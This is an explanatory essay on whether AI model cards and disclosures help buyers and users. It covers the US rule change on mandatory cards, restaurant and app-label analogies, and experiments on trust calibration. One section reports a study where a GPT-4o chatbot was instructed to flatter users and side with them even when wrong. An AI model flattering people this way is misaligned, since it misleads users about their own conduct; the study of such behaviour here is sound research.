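The US rule for health-record software, in force since January 2025, is a rare example of mandatory model cards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes that the 31 required items included who paid for a predictive tool, its known risks and how the developer would monitor it.

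On 26 October 2026, the health department finalised a rule that abolishes the requirement, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The timetable is in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) by ONC, the office within the department that certifies health-record software. Under that timetable, the rule takes effect around the end of December, so the compulsory cards will have lasted about two years.

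ONC argued for abolishing the model card requirements partly because there was no evidence that they had improved patients' outcomes, according to MedCity News' *What Is HHS Proposing in Its New Rule?* (2025). A California Department of Justice letter opposing the change (2026) quotes ONC as writing that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed any of the required information, and that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with it.

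The lack of public evidence is a weak reason to think nobody read the cards. Hospitals seldom publish records of which pages their staff open, and ONC made this argument less than a year after the requirement began. Software makers could answer the question much better from their access logs. An effect on patients' outcomes is also hard to show so soon, because a card can affect them only if it leads a hospital to reject a tool or use it differently.

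California's reply shows that hospitals want the information, but not that they have used it. In an inquiry that began in August 2022, many hospitals told the state that they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how the vendors had built the tools. The state also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 responses from its members rated transparency as important. The coalition promotes model cards, so its members are likely to say this, and people often value information that they never read.

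The letter also describes a case in which one fact could have changed a purchase. American hospitals and insurers used a prediction tool to find patients who needed extra care. The tool treated past health spending as a measure of medical need. A 2019 study in *Science* showed that it underestimated Black patients' needs because they had less access to care and therefore lower spending. A card stating that the tool predicted spending would have given a careful buyer the chance to notice the problem, though the buyer would still have had to realise why predicting spending mattered.

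There is no well-documented case of a company, hospital or public agency refusing or restricting an AI deployment because of something it read in a model card. Undocumented cases may well exist, since buyers rarely explain publicly why they rejected a product. Federal agencies now have instructions to ask vendors of language models for cards, but that does not show that agencies use the cards to make decisions.

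### Developers' own release decisions

There is much better evidence that the tests reported in cards affect what developers release. For example, OpenAI added extra biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent and initially planned to restrict GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. Such decisions change what customers can deploy, whether or not they read the cards.

The cards reported these decisions, but OpenAI made them because of its test results and safety policies. A company could run the same tests and impose the same restrictions without publishing anything. Publication might still matter if it leads a developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, or makes a bad result harder to ignore. Mitchell and colleagues hoped for this effect in 2018. It is plausible, but no company has publicly said it changed a release because it would have had to report the result.

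A card can also come too late to influence a model's first users, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Lessons from restaurants and apps

Other kinds of disclosure have changed what people buy. For example, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in 1998. A restaurant that scores at least 90 out of 100 in a county inspection can display an A near its entrance. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose after the change and that customers became more responsive to differences in hygiene. Restaurants had a reason to improve because customers could see their grades.

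Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, but this finding has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) shows that a large salmonella outbreak hit southern California before grading began. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. So even a disclosure that changes customers' choices may not reduce harm, which is another reason not to treat downloads as a measure of safety.

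Apple's privacy labels have a weaker record. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in labels stating what data their apps collect, and it shows these labels on each app's download page. Shikun Zhang, Yuanyuan Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* and found that the labels' structure and unfamiliar terms confused people. In January 2021, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* found that many of the labels he checked were false.

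The privacy labels may still have affected choices. *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2021) estimates that weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by 14% relative to its Android version after its label appeared. The fall was larger for apps that collected more data. If that estimate is right, developers who admit to collecting data lose users to those who conceal it on their labels. Unchecked model cards could give developers the same incentive to leave out bad results.

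These examples suggest that a disclosure is more likely to work when the measure is simple, people see it as they are choosing, and someone other than the seller checks it.

| Disclosure | Simple measure | Seen at the moment of choice | Checked by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes, one letter | Yes, near the entrance | Yes, by county inspectors |
| iPhone privacy labels | Partly; standard categories but confusing terms | Yes, if the user scrolls down to them | Not reliably |
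| Hugging Face cards | Rarely | Yes, on the model's page | Rarely |
| System cards for the most capable models | No, often hundreds of pages | Usually not, because they are separate documents | Partly, by outside testers |

A single letter grade for AI safety would be simple but could easily mislead, because a language model may refuse dangerous requests reliably and still leak private data. Kitchen inspectors look for a more limited set of hazards. A grade also can't help people choose if nearly everything gets the same one, and *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A.

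A few separate results would be more useful, such as the success rate of a standard set of attacks or the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Hugging Face could show them on a model's page, beside the capability scores already there.

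## Do disclosures help people trust AI systems to the right degree?

Users may trust a model too much or too little even if a better card brings it more downloads, as in part of Liang and colleagues' experiment. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers judge research summaries, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may give a chatbot a low trust rating in a survey and still follow its advice. Calibrated trust means relying on a system more where it is reliable and less where it is not.

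Suppose a tool gives advice on 100 difficult yes-or-no cases and is right in 50 of them. Without a model card, a user follows 70% of both the correct and the incorrect advice.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 50 |
| Card that makes the tool look impressive | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50 |
| Card that explains where the tool fails | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 75 |

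The impressive card increases trust and reliance but doesn't increase the total number of correct decisions. If the tool were right in 80 cases, the same card would raise correct decisions from 62 to 74, because the user would more often follow a tool that is usually right. But the user would be no better at spotting its mistakes, and would accept 18 wrong answers instead of 14.

To measure whether people trust an AI tool to the right degree, researchers have to record both what people did and whether the tool was right. Many studies of AI disclosures don't record both. Studies also test very different disclosures, such as a notice that AI wrote something, a warning about a known fault, or a full model card. These give people different information, so a result for one may not hold for the others.

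### Notices that AI was involved

People tend to rate advice lower when they think AI wrote it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared groups of 350 people who saw medical advice labelled as the work of a human, an AI, or a human with AI. People rated the "human" advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than the "AI" advice. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the "human" label would give the higher rating about 58% of the time.

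Such a notice doesn't indicate whether the advice is right, so it can't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. These results therefore have little bearing on model cards, whose readers already know they are reading about an AI model.

### Warnings about a known fault

Some chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and take their side even when the users are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning protects people from this. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and a third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw the same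 warning with an added statement that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The table gives the effects of the two warnings in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| What people reported afterwards | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
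|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Even the largest effect is small. About 55% of the time, someone who saw the first warning would give a lower moral trust rating than someone who saw no label.

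The difference between perceptions and influence is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. The longer warning reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, though only the first is statistically significant. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and the 95% intervals for that belief include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20. A large protective effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

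Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not reduce that feeling. Because the chatbot always took the user's side, the experiment could not test whether a warning helps people tell sound advice from flattery.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a software tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany the scores, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested warnings of this kind on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes so participants' answers could be checked.

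According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. People also didn't get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. The results were essentially the same when the researchers worded the warnings more plainly and added that the tool's accuracy was low. This is understandable, because a juror can't tell from a low overall accuracy which scores are wrong.

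*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning. The researchers asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI tool's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw confident examples, unconfident examples, both or neither. The researchers measured calibration as the gap between people's trust ratings and the tool's performance.

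The five introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in that gap for ratings of individual cases, while the set of cases a person saw explained about 31%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the tool matters more than what people learn beforehand. But if everyone had rated every prediction 70 out of 100, the gap would still have varied with how well the tool did on each set. The introductions and the sets of cases explained similar shares of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, at 5.4% and 6.4%.

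People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but they never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that AI disclaimers create overconfidence. This is the strongest claim about disclaimers, but it has the least support. The study's 378 responses came from only 52 people, who rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top.

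People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for the bold disclaimer, and the disclaimer's position had no statistically significant effect. The average was still 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, which suggests that the question did not measure what it was meant to.

The study could not have detected overconfidence, because it did not compare people's ratings with the paragraphs' accuracy. The claim that disclaimers increase trust rests on written comments, including one from a person who found the AI more convincing because it seemed aware of its limits. Some people may well react that way, but the study does not show that disclaimers generally increase trust.

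Findings about warnings apply best to cards whose limitations sections contain only general cautions, as many on Hugging Face do. Cards can also give specific facts about a model. One experiment gave people facts that didn't show where the model failed, and another gave them facts that did.

### Facts that mislead and facts that help

True information can make a bad model look good. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted every Black male law graduate would fail the bar exam and every other graduate would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

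The researchers randomly divided 83 people into three groups and showed everyone eight candidates, each with the model's prediction. One group also saw accuracy statistics. Another saw those statistics plus charts of each candidate's grades and other characteristics, and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it revealed how the model worked.

People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also wrongly followed it more often (89.3% of errors against 75.3%) and trusted it more than the group with the least information did. This is close to the example of the invented card, which increases reliance on right and wrong advice alike. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups.

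A breakdown of the predictions by race and sex would have exposed the model immediately. Correll and colleagues didn't show one to any group, so their experiment doesn't show how many people would have acted on it.

An earlier experiment did give people results by subgroup. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked 225 people to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and some had the same help plus a short note whenever an item belonged to a type on which the AI did badly. Ten of the 30 items came with a note.

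The notes could make people and the AI more accurate together in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on items with notes and tended to rely on it more for the rest, so their trust was better calibrated. The notes did not always help, because the benefit depended on whether people could already see that the AI was wrong and whether they could find the right answer themselves. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, since each group had only 25 people for each task.

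The notes did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the improvement. Such a survey could also have exaggerated the benefit of the warnings about flattery.

Cabrera and colleagues provide the best evidence for reporting the disaggregated results that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in 2018. However, Cabrera and colleagues showed their notes beside the item while people were deciding. Someone who reads the same fact in a model card must remember it weeks later and recognise the case it applies to.

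### Do readers understand cards and labels?

Readers who misunderstand a model card can't use it to judge how far to trust the model. In *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning read a standard card for a model that sorted sentences into positive and negative. Almost half couldn't correctly explain what the model did, and one mistook the training dataset for the model.

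The analysts then tried an interactive card with a plain summary, charts of results by group, and a box for testing their own sentences. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand, but all the analysts had seen the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model. Crisan and colleagues did not measure whether the new card changed how much anyone relied on the model. Two analysts worried that more guidance on safety could create a false sense of security.

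Simpler labels have similar problems. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom used or built AI at work, about labels modelled on the EU's energy ratings for appliances. Many liked seeing accuracy, speed and energy use at a glance, but some misread the measures. One thought "robustness" meant that the model seldom made things up, when it actually meant resistance to deliberately altered images.

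The interviewees' trust in a label depended partly on who issued it, and they disagreed about who that should be. They had volunteered to be interviewed about labels that the research team had designed, so they probably viewed the labels more favourably than most people would.

A short document can be more useful than a long one. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card with a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits in a study with 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Developers rated the card's usability 67 out of 100 and the report's 59. Participants also did better work on a writing task with the card. The study didn't test whether either document helped people judge when to rely on the system.

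### Trials with doctors

No published trial appears to have given professionals a full model card and measured whether they became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The closest is *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a survey experiment conducted with 420 American doctors in 2023 and early 2024. The doctors read about an imaginary patient and an AI tool that recommended for or against treatment. Some read five sentences about the tool, while others read ten, which also covered where its developers had trained it, what data they had used and its AUC.

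The extra information had no significant effect on the doctors' confidence, their view of the tool's effectiveness or their treatment decisions. Agreement with "I am confident in this decision" was 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale with the extra information, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

The trial varied the amount of information but not the tool's performance, so it can't show whether doctors would have relied less on a tool with a poor AUC. The imaginary patients also had no known correct treatment, so the researchers couldn't measure calibration.

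*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* assigned ten doctors in Japan to do a trust-calibration exercise while diagnosing with AI, and compared their diagnoses with those of ten doctors who worked without the exercise. The doctors who did the exercise got 41.5% of diagnoses right and the others got 46%, which is not a significant difference. Those who did the exercise judged correctly whether to trust the AI in 61.5% of cases. They made the right diagnosis in 54.5% of those cases, but in only 20.8% of the cases where they misjudged whether to trust it. Better calibration may have led to better diagnoses, or some cases may have been easier both to diagnose and to judge whether the AI was right.

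Other clinical studies have been more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Relevant explanations, signals of the AI's confidence and feedback on its performance all affected how closely the two matched. Clinicians usually see these while using a tool, as Cabrera's participants saw their notes, whereas a model card is a separate document.

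### Expert readers and the public

Doctors and patients may want different facts about an AI tool, and may use the same facts differently. In interviews for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor wanted to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity before trusting it. Another said that a briefing on its high sensitivity had reassured her about X-rays it reported as normal. Her reasoning was sound, because a highly sensitive tool misses few abnormal X-rays, but it depended on knowing what sensitivity means.

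Patients seem to give weight to assurances they can understand. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 Americans labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. High accuracy, regulatory approval, checks by a doctor and an explanation of the AI's added value each made people 14% to 19% more likely to trust the app. Details about privacy and safety management mattered less. People who can't test the app can reasonably rely on a regulator, but whether they trust the app to the right degree then depends on how well the regulator assessed it.

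Expertise alone doesn't ensure that people trust AI to the right degree. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less than junior ones, who had more to gain from its help. This difference between the groups is sensible, but individual clinicians often could not tell which recommendations were wrong.

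One specialist who reads a card can also change how a whole hospital relies on a tool, for example by switching it off for older patients if the card shows that it often misses a disease in that group. Experiments that give a disclosure to the person making each decision can't measure this benefit.
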